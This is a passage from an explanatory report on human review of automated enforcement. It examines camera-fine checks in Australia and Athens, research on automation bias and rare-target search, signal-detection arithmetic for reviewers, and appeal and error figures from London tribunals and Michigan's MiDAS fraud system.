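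| --- | --- | --- |
| Software checks | 208.4 million assessments | 1,000 |
| Contractor's staff review | 2.7 million | 147 |
| Officials or police review | 137,000 | 7 |
| Fines | 114,000 | 6 |
| Contractor's staff reject | 95% | 95% |
| Officials or police reject | 17% | About 14% |

The first rows aren't directly comparable, because Queensland can assess one photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. The last Victorian figure, "7", is rounded and could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5, so the police rejected between 8% and 20% of what reached them.

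Jenoptik's staff check the images in three rounds. One employee discards those that show no offence. A team leader then checks the camera session, for example whether the camera was in the right location. Finally, two employees judge each remaining image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides, and if the staff are still unsure, the image goes to the police.

If each of those two employees missed one wrong flag in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one wrong flag in a hundred would get past both. In practice their mistakes are partly related, since a wallet that looks like a phone to one person is likely to look like a phone to the next. The second check helps most with lapses of attention, because two people seldom lose concentration on the same picture.

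Jenoptik gave the auditors a photograph of a wallet as an example of an object its staff could mistake for a phone. Staff who can't tell what a driver is holding may reject the image. This protects innocent drivers better than the presumption New South Wales proposed in 2019, although it must also let some guilty ones go.

The auditors concluded that the process for verifying images and issuing fines works as intended, and that the police's decision-making reduces the risk of incorrect fines. They added that the police have a reason to get it right because they bear the cost and risk of a court case when a driver contests a fine. The finding carries some weight because the same auditors criticised other parts of the system, including how the police choose camera sites and how long the department kept images. But the finding concerns the procedure, meaning who checks what and in which order,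 and the auditors did not report how many of the 188,493 fines were wrong. The justice department also relies on unverified figures that Jenoptik reports about itself for some of the company's performance indicators.

### What the Athens police threw out

The cameras in Athens did much worse at first. Greece began a pilot there at the end of 2025 with eight cameras at six dangerous spots, according to Skai.gr (2026), a Greek news site. In June 2026, figures for April and May leaked to the Greek press. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) reports that the cameras had produced about 13,000 flags and that police officers had rejected about 5,100 of the roughly 5,500 they had examined. LiFO's *«Έξυπνες κάμερες»: Καταγγελίες για μεγάλο ποσοστό αστοχίας* (2026) gives the same breakdown of the rejections, 3,800 speeding flags and 1,300 others, under a headline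 about failure rates that "reach 90%".

The leaked numbers do not support that headline. Police dropped all 3,800 speeding flags, regardless of the cameras' accuracy, because they relied on a car's average speed between two points and Greek law had no framework for fining people on that basis. Of the other 1,700 flags they examined, officers rejected 1,300, or about 76%. Carscoops' 3% approval rate also understates the cameras' performance, because it divides the 400 approved flags by all 13,000, including some 7,500 that nobody had examined yet.

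The 76% rejection rate in Athens is lower than the rates at which reviewers reject cases in Queensland and Victoria, where the same kind of filtering is seen as a sign that the system works. The rejections looked like a scandal in Athens partly because the public had expected the cameras to be right.

The mistakes were easy for a person to spot. The software had marked dark objects as phones and flagged drivers who were vaping or changing gear. It had also flagged empty passenger seats for not wearing a seatbelt, as well as drivers whose dark shirts hid the strap. A reviewer needs no training to reject a flag on an empty seat, so the Athens officers may have had easier cases than reviewers who have to tell a wallet from a phone.

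The leaked count is hard to reconcile with the official one. Skai.gr reports that the authorities had confirmed 2,453 violations by early June, about six times the 400 in the leak. The leak may have covered only some types of offence.

The Greek motoring site NewsAuto published fuller figures in September. Its report, *«Σβήσανε» 21.073 κλήσεις από τις κάμερες* (2026), counts 21,073 flags up to 22 July that failed the check before the driver received a fine.

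| Reason for rejecting the flag | Flags | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle close to the stop line, but no proof of an offence | 7,039 | 33.4% |
| Emergency or state vehicle on duty | 6,051 | 28.7% |
| Poor image or difficult night conditions | 4,732 | 22.5% |
| Traffic officer present, or another lawful departure from the signals | 1,958 | 9.3% |
| Several vehicles in the picture, or a problem with the number plate | 789 | 3.7% |
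| Driver was avoiding a crash | 28 | 0.1% |
| Other | 476 | 2.3% |

By late July, the authorities had confirmed 4,127 violations, which suggests they rejected roughly 84% of the flags they decided. The list has no row for average speed, phones or seatbelts, and its "other" category is far too small to include the 5,100 rejections from the spring. Either the two counts cover different offences or one of them is wrong.

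In 8,037 cases, or 38%, there was a lawful explanation for what the camera had recorded. The vehicle was on an official mission, an officer was directing traffic, or the driver had swerved to avoid a crash. Unlike the New South Wales reviewers in the young woman's case, reviewers in Athens could allow an exception when the evidence showed that one might apply. An early check can therefore do more than correct the software's image-recognition errors.

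Other rows don't show that the driver was innocent. Some of the 7,039 drivers near the stop line may well have crossed it, and a car in a dark, grainy picture may have run a red light. The police rejected those flags because they couldn't prove the offence. That is the right decision, but it means we can't count every rejected flag as wrong.

The Greek government preferred to judge the system by its appeals, pointing out that drivers had filed 420 objections by late May and that the state had accepted only 52, about 2% of the 2,453 confirmed fines. In July the digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, said that any errors had been eliminated, according to Τα Νέα's *«Έξυπνες» κάμερες* (2026). As in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the appeal figures leave out errors that nobody appealed. Most of the successful objections, Carscoops reports, involved medical emergencies, which a camera would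 rarely show.

If the leaked figures are right, there were also too few reviewers. Eight cameras produced over 210 flags a day in April and May, and officers examined about 90. NewsAuto reports that by September 380 more cameras were running and the government was buying another 1,000. The new cameras detect only red-light violations, so each may produce fewer flags, but the government will still need many more officers, or officers will have to spend much less time on each picture.

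### Mistakes that are not in the picture

Cameras on New York City's buses photograph cars that block bus lanes and stops. In 2024, they led to about 3,800 wrongful tickets, more than 870 of them for legally parked cars. A person was supposed to review every ticket. Alameda, California, had similar errors with its bus cameras.

Even a careful reviewer can approve tickets like these. A bus camera relies on a map of where drivers may not stop. If the map shows a bus stop where there isn't one, the reviewer sees a stationary car with a readable plate at a listed bus stop. The picture matches the rule, so the reviewer approves the ticket. The mistake is in the map, which the reviewer takes as given. A sign at the kerb might expose the mistake, but only if the sign is in the frame and the reviewer thinks to read it.

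Warning periods create the same difficulty. When an authority introduces cameras, it may send only warnings at first while drivers get used to them. Victoria sent advisory letters from 31 March 2023 and began issuing fines on 1 July. Because an offence looks the same in a photograph from 30 June as in one from 1 July, a reviewer can be right that the driver is holding a phone and still approve a fine that the authority had promised not to impose, unless the software blocks it or someone checks the date.

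More reviewers would not help, because the mistake isn't visible in the picture. If the map puts a bus stop in the wrong place, every reviewer sees the same convincing photograph and approves the fine. The mistake also repeats. While mistaking a wallet for a phone leads to one wrong fine, an error in the map leads to one for every car that parks there until somebody corrects it.

Victoria's session check is better suited to such errors because it covers a whole batch of images at once. A team leader checks whether the camera was in the right location, and if the session is invalid, every image from it is discarded. But a team leader can confirm where a trailer stood without knowing that an update has changed what the software flags. VAGO found that the department could not be certain which version of the software the cameras had been running from March 2024, and the department fixed this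 only in December 2025.

The 3,800 speeding flags in Athens were a batch error that somebody caught. No officer could have seen from a photograph that the law didn't allow average-speed fines, but one person who knew the law could clear all the flags at once. *Φιάσκο με τις κάμερες* (2026), a November report by the Greek radio station Focus FM, describes a batch error that wasn't caught before the fines were issued. The photographs may have been good, but the authorities had to cancel thousands of camera fines after drivers had begun paying, because the responsible services had left an administrative step unfinished.

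Drivers can catch some of these errors more easily than any reviewer, because they can walk back to the kerb and read the sign. The authority learns of such an error only if a driver complains, but a single complaint can uncover hundreds of wrong tickets if the official who receives it checks the map as well as the picture.

### How many wrong fines get through?

Nobody can tell from the number of flags reviewers reject how many of the remaining fines were wrong. Even with a high catch rate, the share of wrong flags that reviewers cancel, a large share of the fines can be wrong if the software flags enough innocent drivers. Suppose that all of the roughly 2.586 million flags Queensland's reviewers rejected in 2024 were wrong. If 1,000 of the 114,000 fines were also wrong, the catch rate would be 99.96%, and about one fine in 114 would be wrong. If 10,000 were wrong, the catch rate would still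 be 99.6%, but about one fine in 11 would be wrong.

The more useful number is the share of issued fines that are wrong, which an authority could estimate with a blind re-check. The authority would mix a random sample of issued fines with images that reviewers had rejected, remove all signs of the earlier decisions, and ask experienced people to judge every case again. Including rejected images keeps the second reviewers from assuming that every case led to a fine, and shows how often the first reviewers let off someone who had committed the offence. Planting images with known answers among a reviewer's daily cases tests the reviewer but does not measure the error rate in real fines.

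The sample doesn't need to be huge. If 10 fines out of 1,000 were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.5% and 1.8% (the usual 95% interval), which is roughly 550 to 2,100 of Queensland's fines that year. If the re-check found no wrong fines, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 340 fines.

Queensland's transport department audits weekly whether the software's results are consistent with human assessments and meet accuracy standards. This is a sensible way to monitor the software, but it uses human judgement as the standard, so the comparison shows agreement if the software and the reviewer both mistake a wallet for a phone. Victoria's department samples some of Jenoptik's data, asks the company to account for rejected images and pays a separate firm to test changes to the software. VAGO does not report a blind re-check of fines that the police had issued.

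Privacy rules complicate such a study. In Victoria, the department must delete images that show no offence within 24 hours if the software rejects them, and within 30 days if people reject them later, or six months if it needs them for monitoring. The auditors found that the department broke these limits while assessing the software's accuracy. Issued fines would be easier to study because the authority keeps those images as evidence, but a study that includes rejected images has to collect them before they are deleted.

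A blind re-check that used only the photographs would also repeat some of the original mistakes. It would probably have approved New York's tickets to legally parked cars a second time, and it would have confirmed the young woman's fine in New South Wales, because the blur would still hide her friend. To find such errors, the people re-checking would need the street signs, the dates of any warning period and the legal basis for the fine, and in her case they would have to ask the driver.

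## Why do reviewers approve wrong machine outputs?

Reviewers can't catch a mistake that nothing on their screens reveals, such as a bus stop mapped in the wrong place. But they also approve outputs they have the evidence to reject. The usual explanation is automation bias, though support for it from recent experiments is weaker than its reputation suggests. In one of the newest, people rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

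### How often do people defer?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023. The researchers asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums and played a game that showed how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers could therefore measure the result of each choice, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

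About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told this last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory grades as readily as the fair ones. Those who decided without a model favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair model and became a preference for men among those who used the discriminatory one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

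Yet the professionals didn't defer much to the machine. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The two findings are compatible, because advice that changes only one choice in twenty still makes the overall result discriminatory if it always disadvantages the same people.

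The experiment is weaker evidence that people overlook bias. The discriminatory models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones, and most participants would have earned more by following either kind than by making their own choices, so someone who noticed the bias had a financial reason to go along with it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

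*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. When an AI system gave incorrect advice, 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the West Point group followed it. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake and discounted correct advice, which in enforcement means letting a guilty person off.

Older work, often cited as proof of deference, has more complicated findings. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked about 550 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Each worker judged 25 defendants from short profiles, and roughly half the workers also saw a risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. They were also poor at judging the score's accuracy and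 their own. When they saw the score, their risk estimates went up for Black defendants and down for white ones.

These workers departed from the score often enough to lose some of its accuracy, but not in the cases where doing so would have helped. Telling reviewers like these to trust the machine less would make them reject more outputs, but it wouldn't make them better at identifying the wrong ones.

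Reviewers may miss more errors as they get used to a system's outputs. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments in which people given direct answers came to rely on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no such effect in a short task. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference to how people handled the other seven. But an officer who has seen thousands of correct flags has had far more time to form a habit than someone checking ten figures.

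Workers' existing views of AI mattered more. Sceptical workers caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for a more selective kind of deference in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants used performance predictions to decide about teachers' contracts. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

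The first experiment, with 605 people, found no automation bias, since participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904, also found none. But participants were more likely to act on a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it supposedly came from the algorithm or the expert, because it gave them a respectable reason to act on their own prejudice.

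The third experiment repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants, but the selective pattern didn't appear. The researchers ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, and one experiment can't separate the two explanations.

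Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals overrode the fair model in favour of the kinds of applicant they already preferred, and followed the discriminatory model more often when its preferences matched their own. A reviewer like this may catch 70% of the wrong flags on people she identifies with and 30% of those on everyone else. If the two groups receive equal numbers of wrong flags, her overall catch rate is 50%, and an authority that looks only at the average will miss the difference between the groups.

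### What the child-welfare screeners knew

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners decide which reports the county should investigate, and they see a risk score from 1 to 20 that software computes from county records. For a time, a technical fault fed the software some wrong inputs, so some scores were too high or too low.

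*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared the scores the screeners saw with the scores the software should have produced. The screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

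The screeners had information that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had said about the child, which wasn't included in the score. They could also look up the family's history, so a low score for a family with years of serious reports would look strange. Because the job was older than the software, the county also had staff who knew how to do it without a score. An officer who approves phone-camera fines has only the picture that the software has already classified, and a clerk who receives a fraud score with no file behind it has even less.

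A later study of the same hotline, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), found that if the county had followed the software alone, it would have investigated reports about Black and white children at rates 20 percentage points apart. The screeners' actual decisions reduced that gap to 9 points. The screeners told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the software couldn't take into account.

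This evidence comes from only one county, and reviewers who were less likely to follow wrong scores may not have caught most of them. But other research supports the finding. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four all tested experts on work that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task and often no knowledge of it. Where studies did find the bias among experts doing their own work, it was much weaker.

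Radiologists are a troubling exception. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists, doing a version of their own job, read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. One difference from Allegheny County may be that the radiologists and the supposed AI judged the same image, while the screeners had a second source of information that could contradict the score.

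The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment also did much worse when a mistake wasn't visible on the page. They caught 82% of figures with a misspelt number and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to understand the rules for what counted as an emission, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. In enforcement, a flag that ignores a legal exception is this kind of mistake, because the picture may be clear but the reviewer still has to know and remember that the exception exists.

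### Looking for something rare

Reviewers also miss wrong flags because there are so few of them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Some of these misses were slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often pressed "absent" too quickly, realised their mistake and corrected it if the experiment let them. But when Wolfe's group used more difficult searches that resembled airport baggage screening, people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers. Their experiments also showed that people had become readier to say that nothing was there, but no worse at telling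 a target from a harmless object.

Signal detection theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong flags from right ones, from her criterion, which is how much doubt she needs before she cancels a flag.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of them and never overrides a correct one. She overrides 5 flags, or 0.5%. A colleague who overrides 5 flags at random has the same override rate, but has about a 95% chance of missing all 10 wrong ones. Even a perfect reviewer would override only 1%, so a low rate alone doesn't show whether anyone is checking the flags.

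In practice, the diligent reviewer will also cancel some right flags. Say she cancels 1% of them, about 10. The theory measures her sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is her catch rate, F is the share of right flags she cancels, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Her d′ is z(0.50) − z(0.01), or about 2.33. If she keeps that sensitivity but changes her criterion, the standard version of the theory predicts these results:

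| What she aims for | Wrong flags cancelled, of 10 | Right flags cancelled, of 990 | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest mistakes in total | 2 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Catching half the wrong flags | 5 | 10 | 1.5% |
| Avoiding wrong penalties, counted as ten times as bad as missed breaches | 6 | 16 | About 2% |
| Catching eight in ten wrong flags | 8 | 68 | 7.6% |

In the first row, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts a wrong penalty and a missed breach as equally bad, will approve eight of the ten wrong flags. She does so because wrong flags are so rare that a slightly doubtful flag is still probably right, not because she is lazy or in awe of the machine. She should cancel a flag only if what she sees is at least 99 times as likely for a wrong flag as for a right one. If she treats a wrong penalty as ten times as bad as a missed breach, that threshold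 falls to about 10.

Some approvals of wrong flags reflect a choice about which mistakes matter more, and reviewers may not know they are making it. An authority that tells its staff only to be accurate is, in effect, telling them to approve most doubtful cases. The officials who do the final check of camera images therefore have a reason besides habit to approve doubtful ones.

### The price of saying no

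An employer can also change a reviewer's criterion without instructing her, by making outputs more trouble to reject than to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

Beck and colleagues tested one such difference by letting half of their workers reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. The second group rejected fewer figures. They let more wrong ones through but wrongly rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the first group). The extra work seems to have raised the amount of doubt people needed before they objected. A company that wants clean data may find this trade acceptable, but when an authority is issuing penalties,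 each additional wrong approval penalises someone who shouldn't have been penalised.

Some immigration officials in the UK may work under a similar arrangement. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to case records and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained under freedom of information law. By its account, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

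The Home Office disputes that this amounts to automation. It told the UK's information regulator, the ICO, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because an official still has to enter it in a separate casework system. The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024).

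That separate step is a weaker safeguard if officials copy across what they have already accepted instead of thinking again. It also doesn't answer the complaint about reasons. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without recording their reasons. An official may have thought hard and written nothing down, so missing reasons don't prove that nobody checked, but a later reader can't tell whether anyone did. The tool was still among the systems that *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) listed in October 2026.

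Asking officials to explain why they reject a machine's output could help the Home Office find faulty rules, and it might discourage the selective overriding that Gaudeul and colleagues observed. But if officials have to explain only their rejections, agreeing is always easier.

Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to approve wrong outputs. The EDPS notes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. In enforcement, an official has more reason to fear clearing a real fraudster than approving a wrong flag. She departs from the system under her own name, but her employer may never hear of a wrong approval unless the person flagged complains. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews said they lacked feedback on their own performance and the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override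 it.

Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance, although his article gives no figures. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that extra time has a mixed effect. After they allowed for differences between workers, those who spent longer caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Extra time per case probably helps most when the reviewer has something further to look up.

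### How officials checked 16,000 student records

In spring 2025, US immigration officials ended the records of thousands of foreign students after matching their names against a crime database. These records show whether a student is lawfully in the country. Andre Watson, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, explained the process under questioning on 29 April, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

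His staff ran just under 1.3 million names through the National Crime Information Center database in batches. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, spent two to three weeks on the work. The searches produced over 16,000 matches. Because two people may share a name, the staff then checked whether each match was the right person, and sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department. The American Institute of Physics also attributes the drop from 16,000 to 6,400 to the removal of false matches.

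If the checking fell within those weeks and the employees did nothing else, they had roughly three to nine minutes per match, not counting the contractors' time. They also rejected about 60% of the matches. Both figures look quite good by the usual measures of human review.

But a correct match didn't mean the student had done anything to lose her status. The database includes people who were arrested but never convicted, and even missing persons. Under the relevant regulation, a student loses her status over a criminal record if she has been convicted of a violent crime that carries more than a year in prison.

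Mansi Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, was charged with shoplifting in 2023, and the charge was dismissed four months later. Officials terminated her record anyway on 4 April 2025. In 2026 a judge ruled the termination arbitrary and capricious. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* notes that the database entry listed the outcome of the charges as "DISMISSED". An official could have caught the mistake by reading the entry and comparing it with the rule, without expertise or a second source of information.

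Watson testified that his staff reviewed the matches case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports that he also acknowledged in affidavits that the outcome of a charge was unknown. An official who knew a charge had been dismissed, or didn't know how it had ended, had no conviction to rely on.

The State Department's check was quicker. Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, found that after receiving the lists, the department took "approximately fifteen minutes" to decide that all the records should end, according to a ruling quoted by Reason, an American magazine. Watson had described answers arriving weekly over at least three weeks. The fifteen minutes may be the time for one decision, and the weeks the time for the whole exercise. Fifteen minutes would allow nine seconds per name if a list held only 100 names, or about a seventh of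 a second if it covered all 6,400.

Watson said that every name came back from the State Department. The department revoked the valid visas of over 3,000 of the students. At the hearing, Judge Ana Reyes rejected the government's description of this as a process. She summarized it as two emails, "here are the people" and "get rid of them all".

Automation bias explains little of this. The first group of reviewers rejected most of the database's matches, so they didn't assume that a match was right. They were checking identity, and may have done that well. The pressure came from their superiors, who had ordered the search. The programme that ran the student database had itself started about six terminations in 2024, and it started about 5,500 between January and early May 2025. Watson's staff called the effort the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative", so they were labelling the students as criminals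 before anyone had read their records. It isn't clear from the evidence given in court that anyone in either department was responsible for checking whether a record was a lawful reason to end a student's status.

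## What happens to people when human review waits for an appeal?

When no official catches an automated system's mistake before it takes effect, the person penalised has to challenge it. They must receive the notice, work out what they are supposed to have done, decide that objecting is worth the trouble, and act before a deadline, but few people complete all these steps.

### Who appeals, and who wins

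London's traffic authorities issued 9,462,185 penalty charge notices (PCNs) in 2024–25 (Moran, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*, 2025). Drivers and owners lodged 48,484 valid appeals that year, about one for every 195 notices (London Tribunals, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025).

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal, a separate body, hears appeals from the rest of England and from Wales. Its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) gives the results of appeals but not the total number of penalties issued, so the share that people contested there is unknown.

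| | London, 2024–25 | Rest of England, and Wales, 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals decided | 43,193 | 21,514 |
| Appeals the driver won | 19,625 (45%) | 7,152 (33%) |
| Wins in which the authority did not contest the appeal | 11,105 | 4,831 |
| Driver's success rate when the authority did contest it | 27% | 19% |

These figures cover more than automated enforcement, because officers on foot still write most parking tickets. Bus lane penalties are a closer match, since cameras usually detect the violations. Drivers won 55% of bus lane appeals in London and 35% elsewhere.

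In most of the cases drivers won, the authority gave up the case. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal explains that appellants sometimes produce evidence the authority hadn't seen, such as proof that they had sold the car. In London, authorities often gave no reason. Some may have looked at the case properly for the first time and found a mistake, while others may have decided that a single penalty wasn't worth the cost of defending.

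Drivers get many more penalties cancelled by complaining to the authority than by appealing to a tribunal. Southend-on-Sea City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* shows that it cancelled 6,405 penalties after informal challenges in 2024–25 and another 2,151 after formal ones. Drivers won only 24 cases at the tribunal, and the council had declined to contest 17 of those. The council also rejected 929 formal challenges, but only 54 appeals reached the tribunal that year, so most people it turned down evidently did not appeal.

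### Why the success rate is not the error rate

The success rate among drivers who appeal may not apply to those who don't. Mr Mustard (2026), a London parking campaigner who blogs under that name, calculated that drivers could overturn about four million more penalties if the 45% success rate on appeal were representative.

They almost certainly aren't representative, because a driver who thinks she did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than one who knows she was in the bus lane. How many wrong penalties there are depends on how many of the wrongly fined drivers appeal. If V is the number of successful appeals and r is the share of wrongly fined drivers who appeal, the number of wrong penalties is V ÷ r. With London's 19,625 successful appeals, that gives very different answers:

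| Wrongly fined drivers who appeal | Wrong penalties | Share of all penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 19,625 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | about 196,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 50 | about 981,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 219, the same as everyone else | about 4.3 million | 45% |

The appeal figures fit every row equally well, so neither a council citing its low number of lost appeals nor a campaigner citing the high success rate can prove that the system is accurate or that errors are widespread.

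The calculation also assumes that tribunals always decide correctly and that every driver who wins did nothing wrong. But some drivers win because the authority made a technical mistake in its paperwork, and some who lose may be innocent. London's adjudicators, the lawyers who decide these appeals, regularly hear from drivers who believe someone has copied their number plate. Often the driver's only evidence is the reference number of a police report, which neither the authority nor the adjudicator can look up.

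### Why people pay penalties they could contest

Money is one reason people don't appeal. A £160 London penalty typically drops to £80 if the driver pays within 14 days. After that, Transport for London (TfL) can refuse the lower amount, according to the *Annual report 2025-26* of the Road User Charging Adjudicators, who hear appeals over London's congestion and emissions charges. A driver can sometimes complain to TfL without losing the discount. In a rejection notice quoted in *TfL issued me a PCN for a vehicle driving on a bus*, a post on a motorists' forum, TfL offered another 14 days at the lower rate. But a driver who then appeals to the adjudicators usually loses the discount.

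A driver who gives in pays £80, while one who appeals and loses pays £160. If her chance of winning is p, she can expect to pay (1 − p) × £160 by appealing, which is less than £80 only if p is above 50%. At London's average of 45%, she can expect to pay £88. If she values the evening she would spend gathering evidence at £20, she needs a chance above 62.5%. So a driver who knows she is innocent but doubts she can prove it may sensibly pay the £80.

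Appeals to London Tribunals are free, and adjudicators ordered costs in the authority's favour in only 74 cases in 2024–25. But a driver who has never appealed may not know that, and the fear of a larger bill is reasonable once the discount has gone.

Procedural rules stop other people from having an appeal heard. In 2025–26, the Traffic Penalty Tribunal declined to register 1,367 appeals because they came at the wrong time, came from the wrong person or lacked information. It gave reasons, so people could try again. Drivers who missed a notice can make a formal statement to a court, which returns their case to the stage they missed. They still have to establish a right to appeal and then win, though many believe the court has already cancelled their penalty.

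A driver's best argument may also not count on appeal. People often tell the road charging adjudicators about illness, bereavement or money trouble. TfL can show leniency for such reasons, but the independent adjudicators can't, and their colleagues at the other two tribunals are similarly limited.

It is harder to tell how income, language and disability affect who appeals. London Tribunals can provide sign language interpreters, breaks during a hearing and help with the appeal form, but only after a person has contacted it to explain what they need. It counts telephone and video hearings but doesn't publish data on appellants' incomes, first languages or disabilities. Nearly 95% of the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's appellants handle their appeal entirely online. This may be because the website is easy to use, or because people who struggle with websites don't appeal. Aziz Huq's claim that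 wealth and education predict who appeals is plausible, but the tribunals' figures aren't enough to test it.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud by questionnaire

Authorities rarely review penalties that nobody has appealed, but Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed tens of thousands of them, so the state has a direct count of how many were wrong.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used its MiDAS software to search for fraud among people who had claimed benefits during the previous six years. It often averaged their wages over each quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of those eight.

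The software then sent her a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had thought she was entitled to benefits. One of the possible answers was "I needed the money". The form did not explain why the agency suspected her, according to the allegations set out in the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The forms went to online accounts, which many people had no reason to check because they had stopped claiming years earlier.

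She had 10 days to reply online, or 14 if she dealt with the agency by post. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if she didn't reply in time. It did the same if she picked certain answers, even if she also denied any intent. MiDAS couldn't assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

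The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, to repay $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an old address, and the agency collected $5,983.71 from her over about two years.

Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Mendyk had reported the wrong earnings, which she said was a mistake, and later signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud. But a system that treats silence as proof of intent cannot distinguish someone who committed fraud from someone who moved house and never saw the notice.

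### What the agency found when it looked again

The 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite for MiDAS comes from only the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

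| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decided by the software | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by the software, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 wrong findings of fraud. Over the same period, only 4,955 cases were settled on appeal, around 7% of the total. Most of the others had not committed fraud, so guilt usually wasn't why they didn't appeal.

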